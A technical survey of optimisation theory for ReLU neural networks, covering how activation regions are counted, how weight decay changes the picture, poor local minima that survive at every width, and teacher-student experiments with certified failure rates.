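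A more serious limitation, which Karhadkar and colleagues state, is that the theorem counts all $2^{md}$ tables, including those that no weights can produce. For 100 examples with ten coordinates, a single unit can produce only about 3 in 10¹⁸ of the conceivable patterns, so a network of ten units can produce about one table in 10¹⁷⁵. The exceptional share ε could contain every table the network can produce.

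Let q be the share of patterns that one unit can produce. The network can then produce a share $q^d$ of the tables, while the bound on the share of bad tables shrinks like $0.72^d$, so the theorem constrains non-empty regions only if q is above 0.72. But q is 1/2 when there are twice as many examples as input coordinates. Karhadkar and colleagues draw their conclusion about non-empty regions for $d_x \ge m$, where a unit can produce every pattern. With that many coordinates, linear regression alone can fit any targets.

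They get a much stronger result for inputs with a single coordinate and units with biases. Each unit is then on to one side of a threshold, so it has only 2m possible patterns on m distinct points. A region is good if its units have thresholds in all the gaps between neighbouring points, plus one unit that is on everywhere. If the patterns are random, this is the coupon collector's problem, the question of how many random draws it takes to complete a set. A width of

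$$d \ge 2m \ln(m/\epsilon)$$

is enough for all but a share ε of the non-empty regions, and a version of the theorem also covers minima on the kinks. For 100 points and a tolerance of 1%, this is 1,843 units, although 50 would be enough by counting independent features.

A region with a full-rank Jacobian may have no critical point. For one-dimensional inputs, Karhadkar and colleagues prove that most non-empty regions contain global minima when the network has at least 2m ln(2m/ε) units with positive output weights and at least that many with negative ones. For the same 100 points, that is 3,962 units in total.

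### Does the count match random networks?

Karhadkar and colleagues avoided empty regions in their experiments by drawing random weights to sample the regions. The Jacobians went from mostly rank-deficient to mostly full rank at a width near $m/d_x$. This width stayed constant when the number of input coordinates, $d_x$, grew in proportion to the number of examples, $m$. The data were Gaussian, and the weights and biases were drawn uniformly between −1/√d and 1/√d.

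In a second experiment, Karhadkar and colleagues fixed the output weights at alternating values of 1 and −1 and used quadratic programming to search each sampled region directly for a global minimum, that is, weights with zero loss. With one input coordinate, most regions contained a global minimum once the width reached about m ln m. Quadratic targets needed less width than random ones. With two or five coordinates, most regions contained a global minimum.

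In the two-input example, only the two regions where all the signs agree contain a poor differentiable minimum. They are a fraction $2^{1-d}$ of the regions at width $d$, or 50% at width 2 and 0.2% at width 10. Counting all conceivable tables would give 62.5% and 0.29% instead.

The share of regions with a poor minimum shrinks much more slowly with width when there is more to fit. Suppose the input has 100 coordinates, and each coordinate has two examples, one with a 1 there and one with a −1, with zeros elsewhere. All 200 targets are 1. Two units are enough by the count of features. But a region contains a poor minimum if all units' weights on any one coordinate have the same sign, because every unit is then off for one of that coordinate's two examples. With $d$ units, the share of such regions is $1-(1-2^{1-d})^{100}$.

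| Width | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair of examples | 50% | 6.3% | 0.20% | 0.006% | 0.0002% |
| 100 pairs of examples | nearly 100% | 99.8% | 18% | 0.6% | 0.02% |

Once the share is small, each extra unit halves it, which is why conditions like the one above contain a logarithm. The minima in the table are less harmful than the percentages suggest. At width 10, about nine in ten of the affected regions fail on only one coordinate, so their lowest loss is 1/2, compared with 100 for a network that predicts zero everywhere.

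### Measuring by volume

Karhadkar and colleagues also prove a result by volume, for Gaussian weights. It depends on how well a random unit separates the examples. Let a be the activation pattern of a random unit on the training inputs. The data have separation γ if, for every nonzero vector u, the product u · a is nonzero with a probability of at least γ. As random units join the network, each one then has a chance of at least γ of adding a new independent direction, until no more are needed. The Jacobian has full rank with a probability of at least 1 − ε if

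$$d \ge \frac{8}{\gamma^2}\ln\frac{d_x}{\epsilon} + \frac{2}{\gamma}\Big(\frac{m}{d_x}+1\Big).$$

For orthogonal inputs γ is 1/2, so 100 orthogonal examples with 100 coordinates need 303 units for a probability of 99%. Similar examples need many more units. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.99, a random unit is active on only one of them 4.5% of the time, so γ is at most 0.045. With 10,000 images of 64 pixels, one such pair raises the required width to about 41,500 units, more than four times the number of images. The theorem has the right form, with $m/d_x$ as the leading term for large m, but on realistic images it can be weaker than the old rule of one unit per example.

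The extension to deep networks returns to that rule. If the last hidden layer has slightly more than m units and the others have on the order of ln m, the Jacobian has full rank for most conceivable combinations of activation tables. The lower layers only have to keep the examples distinct, which random tables do easily. With 10,000 examples, 34 units in a layer are enough to give each example a different pattern with 99% probability. The last layer's table must then have rank m on its own. The count of combinations again includes those whose regions are empty. Karhadkar and colleagues leave a stronger result for deep networks to future work.

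### Weight decay raises the requirement

Weight decay adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. One might expect this to make the surface simpler, since the penalty is convex. Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025), in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, show that for ReLU networks with one hidden layer it greatly increases the width needed. In their theorem, all but a share ε of the non-empty regions contain a global minimum and no poor one if the width is at least on the order of

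$$\min(m^{d_x},\, 2^m)\,\ln(m/\epsilon).$$

Without a penalty on the weights, every set of weights that fits the data is a global minimum, and these are so numerous that they reach into many regions. With even a slight penalty, only the solutions with the smallest weights remain, and these need units with particular activation patterns.

Two units can fit the orthogonal inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with target 1, by fitting one input each, with squared weights that sum to 4. A single unit that is on for both inputs can fit them with a sum of 2√2 ≈ 2.83. If no unit in a region is on for both, the region may still contain a perfect fit, but it doesn't contain a global minimum of the penalised loss. A random unit is on for both inputs with probability 1/4. With 20 orthogonal inputs that all have target 1, the sum is 40 for separate units and 8.9 for a single shared unit, and the probability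 that a random unit is on for all 20 is about one in a million.

The general proof uses the fact that some optimal network has at most m + 1 active units. A region contains a global minimum if its units include the patterns of all these active units, so this is again a coupon-collector problem, but now over all possible patterns. For 100 examples with ten coordinates, a single unit has 3.8 trillion possible patterns, or twice that if we also count the sign of its output weight. The width needed is therefore in the trillions, whereas counting features without weight decay suggests a width of ten.

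For orthogonal inputs this requirement is unavoidable. Let n* be the number of positive or of negative targets, whichever is larger. Boursier and colleagues prove that, for small enough λ, at most a share $d \cdot 2^{-n^*}$ of the regions contain a global minimum, where d is the width. With 40 orthogonal examples, half of them positive, and a width of 10,000, that is fewer than 1% of the regions. Training cannot add required patterns that the starting weights lack, because a unit's pattern on orthogonal inputs does not change during gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with tiny steps. Boursier and colleagues note that Dana, Bach and Pillaud-Vivien (2025) showed that, without weight decay, a width on the order of ln m is enough for gradient flow to fit such data.

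A network can fit the data almost perfectly and still miss the global minimum because its weights are larger than necessary. With λ = 0.001, the difference between 40 and 8.9 adds only 0.031 to the penalised loss.

A region can contain neither a global minimum nor a poor local minimum. Boursier and colleagues sampled 100 regions at each network size for each of five Gaussian data sets, with targets from a teacher network of width 10 and λ = 0.01. Below the predicted width, only a few regions contained a global minimum, but at most about 10% contained a poor local minimum. For orthogonal inputs, however, almost every region contained one or the other, and at small widths it was nearly always a poor local minimum.

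### From regions to training runs

Counting regions treats them all equally, although some are much larger than others. For two inputs in the plane with a correlation of 0.99, a unit is active on exactly one input in two of its four activation patterns, but those two patterns cover only 4.5% of the possible directions of the unit's weights. Boursier and colleagues repeated their experiment with regions drawn from Gaussian weights and found similar results, though somewhat more favourable for some data.

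The volume of a region of weight space indicates only how likely training is to start there. Soudry and Hoffer point out that poor minima in tiny regions might still have exponentially large basins of attraction, the sets of starting points from which training reaches them. Boursier and colleagues consider the landscape results most relevant when the initial weights are large.

The two-input example shows how far apart the count and the outcome can be. Suppose all the weights start as very small independent Gaussian numbers of equal variance, and gradient flow does the training. A unit learns to fit the input 1 only if its input weight w is positive and larger than −v, where v is its output weight. If w is positive but v is more negative than that, the flow drives w to zero, where the unit stays off for both inputs. A unit is useful for the input 1 with a probability of 3/8, and the same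 holds for −1. The probability that no unit learns one of the two inputs is therefore

$$2\left(\tfrac58\right)^d - \left(\tfrac14\right)^d.$$

The failure rate is higher than the share of regions that contain a poor differentiable minimum. It is 72% compared with 50% at width 2, and 1.8% compared with 0.2% at width 10. Most failures begin in a region where the Jacobian has full rank and a perfect solution exists, and end on that region's border, with an input weight of exactly zero and a loss of at least 1/2.

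## Can poor local minima survive at every width?

For almost any data set, a ReLU network with biases has poor local minima at every depth and every width of at least two, and some of them have exactly the same loss as linear regression. In a wide enough network, a path along which the loss never rises connects any such minimum to a global one. However, the loss is constant at the start of this path, so the gradient does not steer gradient descent along it.

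### Copying the linear fit

Suppose a network with one hidden layer, and biases on the hidden units and the output, is trained on the inputs 0, 1 and 2 with targets 0, 0 and 1. A single hidden unit that computes ReLU(x − 1) fits these data perfectly. The best straight line is x/2 − 1/6, which predicts −1/6, 1/3 and 5/6 and has a loss of 1/12.

The network can also reproduce this line. If the first unit has an input weight of 1/2 and a bias of 5/6, its weighted sums are 5/6, 4/3 and 11/6. These are all positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged, and an output weight of 1 and an output bias of −1 then give the line's predictions. Every other unit can have an input weight of 0, a bias of 1 and an output weight of 0, so that it is on for all three inputs but contributes nothing to the output.

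These weights form a local minimum. A small enough change leaves every unit active on every input, so the network still computes a straight line, and no straight line has a loss below 1/12. This argument holds for any number of units.

Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) give the construction for general data in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*. They compute the linear-regression prediction for each example and pick a constant lower than all of them. The first unit outputs the prediction minus this constant, a difference that is always positive, and the output bias adds the constant back. Rescaling the units gives infinitely many such minima.

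The regression formula of Kawaguchi and colleagues agrees with this result. If every unit is on for every example, each unit's tangent features are linear combinations of the input coordinates and a column of ones. Units after the first add nothing to the span of these features, so the projected loss J stays at the loss of linear regression at any width.

### Why the same network can always do better

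The minimum is poor only if other weights give a lower loss. Yun and colleagues construct such weights. They sort the examples by their linear prediction, split the list in two, and use two units to shift the predictions on either side of the split by the same small amount in opposite directions.

Christof and Kowalczyk (2022), in *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima*, derive the same conclusion from the universal approximation theorem, which states that wide enough networks can approximate any continuous function. For ReLU networks and the squared loss, let r be the vector of linear regression's errors (targets minus predictions) on the training inputs. Suppose the outputs of every possible hidden unit on these inputs were orthogonal to r. Then every weighted sum of units would also be orthogonal to r. But a wide enough network can approximate r arbitrarily closely, which would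 be impossible if its outputs were always orthogonal to r, since r · r > 0. So there is some unit whose outputs g satisfy r · g ≠ 0.

A network with two units can use one to copy the linear fit and the other to add s times g. Its loss is

$$L = \tfrac12\|r\|^2 - s\,(r\cdot g) + \tfrac12 s^2\|g\|^2,$$

which is below the linear-regression loss for any small s with the same sign as r · g. In the three-point example, the unit ReLU(x − 1) has r · g = 1/6, and s = 1/6 lowers the loss from 1/12 to 5/72. The minima are therefore poor because of the network's ability to approximate nonlinear functions, and making the network wider only adds to that ability.

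### Deeper networks, other activations and other losses

The construction carries over to deep networks. The first unit of each later layer passes on the positive value it receives, all other units stay on, and the output bias adds the constant back at the end. Small changes still leave a network that computes a linear function plus a constant. He, Wang and Tao (2020), in *Piecewise linear activations substantially shape the loss surfaces of neural networks*, prove a version for any depth and for several outputs. Ding and colleagues prove another, which requires wide layers. The conditions differ as follows:

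| Theorem | Network | Activation | Data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | One hidden layer of at least 2 units, one output | Two linear pieces with different slopes, such as ReLU or leaky ReLU | Distinct inputs, no exact linear fit | Squared |
| He and colleagues | Any depth, every hidden layer wider than the output | Piecewise linear, but not linear | Distinct inputs, no exact linear fit | Continuously differentiable, with zero derivative only at an exact fit |
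| Ding and colleagues | Any depth, every hidden layer wider than the input | Linear on some interval | No exact linear fit, but the network can fit the data | Squared |
| Christof and Kowalczyk | Any depth, at least 2 units in every hidden layer, one output | Continuous, not a polynomial, with a sloping linear segment | Finite or infinite, target not linear | Differentiable, with non-zero derivative except at an exact fit |

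Unless the layers are slightly wider, the second theorem also excludes activations like the absolute value, whose slopes on the two sides of every kink sum to zero. Real data sets nearly always meet the data conditions, because linear regression almost never fits them exactly.

Christof and Kowalczyk add the condition that a best linear fit exists. With cross-entropy loss, no linear fit is best if a linear model can separate the classes, because the loss can then always be lowered further.

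They also generalise the result of Świrszcz and colleagues on dead layers. If one layer's activation is constant on some interval and the target is not constant, poor local minima exist at every width and depth. Their loss equals that of the best constant prediction, which is 1/3 in the three-point example.

These sets of minima have high dimension. With $d_x$ inputs and $P$ parameters, the set of copied linear fits has dimension at least $P - d_x - 1$, and the dead-layer set has dimension at least $P - 1$. A network with 64 inputs, 200 hidden units and one output has 13,201 parameters, so its set of copied fits has dimension at least 13,136. Fitting 10,000 targets exactly imposes 10,000 equations on the weights, which would normally leave a set of only about 3,200 dimensions. Training isn't necessarily more likely to end in the higher-dimensional set, because that depends on how many starting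 points lead to each set.

Activations that curve everywhere, such as the sigmoid, need a different construction, because a small change in the weights can bend the line. Ding and colleagues describe how the predictions can change near a suitable point. Each change is the sum of a constant, a term linear in the inputs, and products of two input coordinates, where some coefficients can have only one sign. With enough examples, there are targets for which every such change moves the predictions further from them, so the point is a local minimum.

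This works for any depth and any width, provided the last hidden layer has at least two units. It requires more than $d_x^2/2 + 3d_x/2$ examples, which is 2,144 for 8-by-8-pixel images but 308,504 for full-size MNIST images, more than MNIST contains. The targets must also be chosen to suit the inputs. Ding and colleagues remove this last restriction for sigmoid networks with one-dimensional inputs and at least as many hidden units as examples. They find poor minima for a set of targets with positive volume.

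That second result contradicts a 1995 theorem by Xiao-Hu Yu and Guo-An Chen that sigmoid networks with one hidden layer and at least as many units as examples have no poor local minima. Researchers had treated the theorem as a main reason to believe that width removes such minima. Very small cases may have made it seem more plausible. Ding and colleagues prove that networks with suitable smooth activations have no poor local minima with one or two examples, and their counterexamples start at three examples.

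### A poor minimum that extra units only copy

The copied linear fit needs units that are on for all the data. This is impossible in a network without biases when the inputs are drawn from a Gaussian distribution, because every unit is off for half of the inputs. Zimmermann and colleagues show that poor minima can persist at every width even in this setting.

Their teacher has two inputs and three hidden units. Without biases, a unit is fully described by the direction of its input weights and its mass, meaning its output weight times the length of its input weights. The teacher's units all have mass 1 and point at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°. The student is trained on the population loss, which is equivalent to having unlimited data. A student with three or more units can match the teacher exactly, yet the loss has a poor local minimum at every such width. At width three this minimum is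 strict when units are described by direction and mass, so that rescaling doesn't count as a change. At larger widths it is flat.

For width three, the proof starts from a numerical candidate for a local minimum. The loss is strongly convex in a small box around this candidate and has a very small gradient at the box's centre, so the box contains exactly one local minimum. Comparing the kinks of the student and the teacher then shows that the loss at this minimum is positive.

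Zimmermann and colleagues extend the result to larger widths using a function F(u), which is 2π times the derivative of the loss with respect to the mass of a unit pointing in direction u. At the minimum, F is zero in the direction of each student unit. Around the third student unit, F curves upward, so placing a little mass in a slightly different direction would raise the loss. Splitting this unit into any number of units that keep its direction and divide its mass among them therefore gives another local minimum.

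In two dimensions, extra units must often share directions with other units. At any critical point with positive student masses, the student has at most twice as many distinct directions as the teacher has units. If the teacher has three units, a student with 1,000 units can have at most six distinct directions at such a point.

Not every poor minimum survives in this way. Huang and colleagues found that with a teacher of 17 units, a student with two extra units was much less likely to end at a poor minimum, and its final losses were concentrated near zero. Whether a minimum survives an extra unit depends on both the teacher and the width.

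#### Adding a linear connection

Adding a direct linear connection from input to output can remove poor local minima that extra width does not. Suppose that both the teacher and the student have such a connection, and that the student learns its own. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that every local minimum with non-negative student output weights is then an exact fit, provided that the student is at least as wide as the teacher, the teacher's output weights are positive, and the teacher's feature directions lie in a plane.

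The proof begins with the identity ReLU(z) = |z|/2 + z/2. It splits the loss of a network without the connection into two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{abs}} + \tfrac18\Big\|\sum_i s_i w_i - \sum_k t_k v_k\Big\|^2.$$

Here $L_{\text{abs}}$ is the loss of the same networks with |z|/2 in place of the ReLU, $s_i$ and $w_i$ are the masses and directions of the student's units, and $t_k$ and $v_k$ are those of the teacher's. The second part measures a mismatch between two linear functions, which a learned connection can remove without changing any unit. This leaves $L_{\text{abs}}$, which has no poor minima under the theorem's conditions.

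The theorem does not rule out poor minima in which some student output weights are negative. The connection also does not remove the minimum that copies the linear fit. If all units are on for all the training data, the network with the connection still computes a linear function plus a constant, so this minimum remains, with the loss of linear regression. For networks without biases and a finite sample, Zimmermann and colleagues prove a weaker result. It covers only minima that have the lowest loss within a fixed distance, and only samples close enough to Gaussian.

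Generative AI found much of the mathematics in this work, and the proof checker Lean has verified the results, which concern networks with one hidden layer. The method uses an exact formula for the expected product of two units' outputs, and deeper networks have no such formula. For deep networks, the theorems of He and colleagues and of Christof and Kowalczyk already settle whether poor minima exist. Whether a learned linear connection can remove any of them is still open.

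### Paths that never rise

In the three-point example, a path leads from the copied linear fit to zero loss without the loss ever rising. The second unit has an output weight of 0, so its input weight and bias can change without affecting the loss. Moving them to 1 and −1 makes the unit compute ReLU(x − 1). The first unit's output weight and the output bias can then shrink to zero while the second unit's output weight rises to 1. When a fraction t of each of these changes is complete, the predictions are a fraction t of the way from the line to the targets, and the loss is (1 − t)²/12.

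*Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* (Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna, 2018) proves that such a path exists from every point if the network has one hidden layer with at least as many units as training examples. This holds for any continuous activation and any convex loss. The proof frees units one at a time. If the units' outputs on the training data don't yet span everything the network could produce, some unit's outputs are a linear combination of the others'. The other units can take over its contribution without changing the loss, which leaves it with an output weight of zero. Its input weights can then change freely until its outputs add something new. Once no further unit could add anything, only the output weights need to change, and that problem is convex.

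A similar path leads out of Zimmermann and colleagues' minimum once the student is wide enough. Their formula for the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{4\pi}\Big(\sum_i s_i F(w_i) - \sum_k t_k F(v_k)\Big).$$

At the minimum, F is zero in every student direction, so the first sum vanishes. Since L is positive, F must be negative in at least one teacher direction, and adding mass there would lower the loss. At width three, no unit is free to do this. At width four, one of two identical units can transfer its mass to the other, turn to that teacher direction without changing the loss, and then grow. At width six, three units can be freed this way and turned to the three teacher directions, after which the loss can fall smoothly to zero. Extra width does not remove the minimum, but it adds a path out of it along which the loss never increases.

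Li and colleagues' theorem on the disappearance of basins is weaker for ReLU networks than it looks, because these networks have no basins at any width. They define a basin as a bounded set of weights with a higher loss at all nearby points outside it. Rescaling a ReLU unit can move the weights arbitrarily far without changing the loss, so no bounded set can have a higher loss all around it. The theorem is more informative for smooth activations. For many of these, if the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples, a tiny change to any starting weights is enough to reach a path along which the loss strictly decreases to the global minimum. For networks with one unit fewer, Li and colleagues construct an activation and targets for which the loss has a poor strict minimum.

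Valleys avoid this problem with bounded sets. A valley is a connected region of weights whose loss lies below some level, and it is bad if the loss can get lower elsewhere. This definition covers cases with no local minimum, such as the cross-entropy example in which the loss keeps falling towards ln 2. *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2019) proves that deep networks have no bad valleys if one hidden layer is wide enough and the activation is piecewise linear and strictly increasing. The result therefore applies to the leaky ReLU but not to the ReLU.

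All these results compare the width with a finite number of examples. For the population loss, Venturi and colleagues prove that no width rules out deep valleys for every data distribution. For a ReLU network of any width with at least two inputs and no biases, and for any chosen amount, some distribution creates a valley from which every path to a global minimum must first raise the loss by at least that amount. They also show that a path from random input weights can usually get close to the best possible loss, and that the remaining gap shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the width.

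### Why gradient descent can still stop there

As in the two-unit example, the path out of the copied linear fit starts flat, so gradient descent does not move. The idle units have zero gradient because changing their input weights has no effect while their output weights are zero, and changing their output weights only adds another straight line to the fit. Boursier and colleagues warn that common training methods can get trapped on such flat stretches in ReLU networks generally. Venturi and colleagues state that their result gives no information about how gradient descent performs.

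In the example, an idle unit starts with an input weight of 0 and a bias of 1, and it must switch off for at least one input before gradient descent can change it. The nearest point where this happens is about 0.45 away, where its weighted sum for the input 2 reaches zero. Beyond that border, the derivative with respect to its output weight is no longer zero. Random noise in the training steps might carry a unit that far. If all the hidden weights and biases are ten times larger and the first unit's output weight is ten times smaller, the predictions are the same but the distance is 4.5. Additional units make it more likely that noise carries one across the border, but they don't make the gradient nonzero.

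### How can these minima be both permanent and rare?

The theorems showing that poor minima are rare allow exceptions, such as the copied linear fit. The three-point example is small enough to list every exception. With a bias, a unit can have six activation patterns on the inputs 0, 1 and 2, so a network of width d has 6^d activation regions. A region contains a poor minimum in only two cases. In the first, every unit is either on for all inputs or off for all of them. In the second, every unit is either off for all inputs or on only for the input 0. Together these cases cover $2^{d+1} - 1$ regions. The table compares their share of all regions with the probability that random weights fall in one of them, if the input weights and biases are independent Gaussians of equal variance.

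| Width | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of regions with a poor minimum | 19% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| Chance that random weights fall in one | 52% | 13% | 1.3% |

The fraction of regions with poor minima and the probability that random weights land in one both fall exponentially with width, but at width 10 the probability is about 400 times the fraction. Only two of the six patterns make a unit linear or dead on all the data, but they cover 65% of the possible directions of the unit's weight and bias. Counting regions therefore makes poor minima look much rarer than they are for random weights. Neither number reaches zero, and the losses at these minima are 1/12, 1/4 and 1/3 at every width.

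## How often does training end in a poor minimum as width grows?

In teacher-student experiments, one network is trained to copy another. When both are ReLU networks with 17 hidden units, nearly 90% of runs end in a poor minimum. Adding one hidden unit to the trained network lowers the failure rate to between 20% and 40%, and adding two lowers it to below 1% by most measurements. These experiments measure where training ends, not just which minima exist.

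### Why copy a known network?

In these experiments, the student f and the teacher f* both add up ReLU units without biases, and every output weight stays at 1:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \max(0,\, w_i\cdot x), \qquad f^*(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \max(0,\, v_j\cdot x).$$

The student has K units with trainable weights $w_i$, and the teacher has M units with fixed weights $v_j$. If K is at least M, the student can match the teacher exactly, so the lowest possible loss is zero and any loss left after full convergence is excess.

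Gaussian inputs make the loss exact as well. If θ is the angle between two weight vectors w and v, the average product of their units' outputs is

$$\frac{\|w\|\,\|v\|}{2\pi}\big(\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big).$$

The population loss is a sum of such terms, so gradient descent needs no training sample and its steps contain no noise.

### Failure rates, certified by computer

Safran and Shamir ran this experiment in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* for every pair of teacher and student widths up to 20 in which the student was at least as wide as the teacher. The teacher's weight vectors were orthogonal and had length 1. They did 1,000 runs for each pair, starting from random Gaussian weights and stopping when the gradient for every unit was below 10⁻⁹. No run ended at a loss between 0.001 and 0.01, so successes and failures were easy to tell apart.

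Safran and Shamir then certified by computer that nearly all the failed runs had stopped close to a local minimum. At the stopping point, let ε be the length of the gradient, λ the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), and B a bound on the third derivatives nearby. Moving a distance t in any direction changes the loss by at least

$$-\varepsilon t + \tfrac12\lambda t^2 - \tfrac16 B t^3.$$

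If ε is tiny, this is positive at a distance just above 2ε/λ. The loss is then higher everywhere on a small sphere than at its centre, so the sphere must contain a local minimum. For one failure with six units, λ was 0.0047, the radius was 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ and the loss was 0.025. The loss cannot fall from 0.025 to zero over such a short distance, so the minimum is poor. The program computed these bounds with guaranteed precision to rule out rounding errors.

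The table gives the share of runs that ended at a certified poor minimum:

| Teacher width | Same student width | One extra unit | Two extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none | none |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 13 | 73% | 1.5% | none |
| 17 | 89.7% | 20.9% | none |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% | not tested |

A student's width relative to its teacher's matters more than its width alone. A student with 20 units ended in a poor minimum in 94% of runs when the teacher had 20 units, in 49.1% when the teacher had 19, and in none of 1,000 runs when the teacher had 18. That last result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

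The poor minima have a fairly low loss. With 17 units in both the teacher and the student, failed runs ended at an average loss of 0.027, while predicting the average target for every input would give 2.9. Adding one student unit made failures rarer, but for teachers of 13 to 17 units the failed runs had a higher average loss. At teacher width 13, the failure rate fell from 73% to 1.5%, while the average loss of failed runs rose from 0.022 to 0.038.

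### One unit pointing the wrong way

In the certified minimum with six units, five student units nearly match five teacher units. The sixth points away from the remaining teacher unit, with a component of −0.60 along it, while the other five lean towards that teacher unit, each with a component of 0.31.

This arrangement nearly works because ReLU(z) = ReLU(−z) + z. A reversed unit gives the right output except for a missing z, which the other units can together supply by tilting toward the neglected direction. The linear part of the student's output is half the sum of its weight vectors. Along the neglected direction, that sum is 5 × 0.31 − 0.60 ≈ 0.94, and the teacher's is 1. Under Zimmermann and colleagues' formula, which splits the loss into a linear part and an absolute-value part, the linear mismatch accounts for only about 2% of the loss. The rest comes from the |z|/2 parts, which no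 longer match the teacher's.

When more units share the correction, each has to adjust less, which may be one reason training fails more often as the teacher network grows.

### Why an extra unit can open a way down

If training has stopped at a poor minimum, we can replace one unit with weights w by two units with weights αw and (1 − α)w, for some α between 0 and 1, and the predictions stay the same and the gradient stays zero. If we then move the two units apart, by εu and −εu for some direction u, their weights still add up to w, so the predictions change only for inputs near the border w · x = 0, where one unit can be on while the other is off. Any change there raises the pair's output above the single unit's, because ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) is never below ReLU(a + b).

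Moving the units apart therefore lowers the loss if the student's predictions near the border are too low on average. To second order, the change is

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2\, p}{2\alpha(1-\alpha)}\; \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-f^*(x))\,(u\cdot x)^2 \;\big|\; w\cdot x = 0\big],$$

where p is the probability density of w · x at zero. If the average is negative for some u, the point is a saddle. A single unit can't use this route. Turning it changes its output on half of all inputs, which adds an upward curvature of ½ in every direction. In the pair, these changes cancel.

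Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, prove that at least one unit has such a direction if the student is no wider than the teacher and the lengths of its weight vectors add up to at most M. At the six-unit minimum above, the lengths add up to 5.98. For every width from 6 to 100, the researchers ran gradient descent 500 times from ordinary random weights and 100 times from very large ones. Every minimum they found met the condition and became a saddle whichever of its units was split.

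The idea predates ReLU networks. *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (Fukumizu and Amari, 1999) studied networks with one hidden layer of tanh units. Starting from a critical point of a smaller network, it duplicated one unit and split its output weight between the copies in proportions λ and 1 − λ. Every value of λ gives a critical point of the larger network, so one critical point becomes a line of them. Whether the points on the line are minima or saddles depends on a matrix that combines the errors with the second derivative of the activation function. For a ReLU, that derivative is zero except at the kink, so only the errors at the border appear in the formula above.

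If the matrix is positive definite, the points with λ between 0 and 1 are local minima and the others are saddles. If it has both positive and negative eigenvalues, all the points are saddles. So an extra unit does not always help, and for one three-unit teacher, poor minima persist at every student width.

Such a line can also slow training for a long time. When Fukumizu and Amari started a network of three tanh units near such a line and updated it on one example at a time, the error hardly fell for about 50,000 passes through the data and then dropped steeply.

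### New minima in wider networks

Splitting explains what happens to the minima of a narrower network, but a wider network can also have minima of its own, which Safran and colleagues note their theorem does not cover. The smallest such case that Safran and Shamir certified has a teacher of eight units and a student of nine. Seven student units nearly match seven teacher units, and the other two point away from the eighth teacher unit. These two are 40° apart, so they are not halves of one split unit. A student that escapes from a saddle by moving a pair of units apart can therefore end in another poor minimum.

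Some minima also need more than one extra unit to become saddles. Arjevani and Field (2022) prove in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* that adding units can turn symmetric poor minima into saddles, and that less symmetric ones require more units. A minimum is more symmetric when more rearrangements of its units, along with the matching input coordinates, leave the weights unchanged. If one of 17 units is reversed, the other 16 can be rearranged in any way, but if three are reversed, units can be rearranged only within the group of three and within the group of 14.

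### Families of minima at discrete losses

Huang and colleagues describe the minima with far fewer numbers than there are weights. For Gaussian inputs, the weighted sums of all student and teacher units are jointly Gaussian, so the loss depends only on their variances and covariances. Up to scaling, these are the overlaps

$$Q_{ik} = w_i\cdot w_k, \qquad R_{ij} = w_i\cdot v_j.$$

Q contains the overlaps between the student's units, and R contains the overlaps between the student's units and the teacher's. With 17 units on each side, there are 442 distinct overlaps for any number of input coordinates. With 784 coordinates, the student has 13,328 weights. During gradient flow, the overlaps follow a closed set of differential equations. The minima are the points where the overlaps stop changing and to which they return after a small disturbance.

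Huang and colleagues sort the minima by the number of reversed units, which are student units that point against a teacher unit. They assume that all reversed units are alike and all aligned units are alike, which reduces the problem at equal widths to 11 equations. The solutions predict a separate loss for each number of reversed units. In the simulations, the final losses clustered tightly around these values, with almost none in between. With 196 to 784 input coordinates and random teacher weights that were only roughly at right angles, the clusters were broader but stayed centred on the predictions.

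The table shows where 10,000 random starts ended with a teacher of 17 units. Runs with no reversed units reached the global minimum.

| Reversed units | Student width 17 | Student width 18 | Student width 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |
| Not listed | 3.85% | 18.79% | 0.01% |

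The last row is the difference between each column's total and 100%. Rounding can't explain it, because each run counts for exactly 0.01%. The published table stops at four reversed units, but the paper also shows minima with five and six at student width 18. An appendix table lists 5.62% of the runs at that width as unconverged. If those runs are also missing from this table, roughly 13% of all runs ended with five or more reversed units.

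Adding one unit beyond equal width removes the minima with one reversed unit, but minima with two or more still exist. Huang and colleagues took poor minima from the equal-width case, added an inactive unit and disturbed the weights slightly. The student moved away from the old minimum, whereas without the extra unit it returned. The minima that still exist at the larger width are new structures that cannot be built by adding an inactive unit to an old one.

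Minima with one reversed unit do not always disappear as width grows. In the certified minimum with eight teacher and nine student units, the student opposes only one teacher direction, but with two units. Safran and Shamir found that minimum in only one of 1,000 runs.

With two extra units, 36 of the 10,000 runs still ended with two or three reversed units. That rate is close to the lowest that Safran and Shamir's experiment could detect. Huang and colleagues ran another experiment with a teacher of 20 units and 1,000 runs per student width, and some runs got stuck at high losses even with two extra units.

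### Success rates that disagree

The paper by Huang and colleagues contains other success rates for the same teacher of 17 units:

| Source of the count | Student width 17 | Student width 18 | Student width 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs sorted by reversed units | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| Comparison of methods, plain gradient descent | 13.25% | 64.18% | 77.50% |
| Comparison of methods, output weights also trained | 13.24% | 67.91% | 99.48% |
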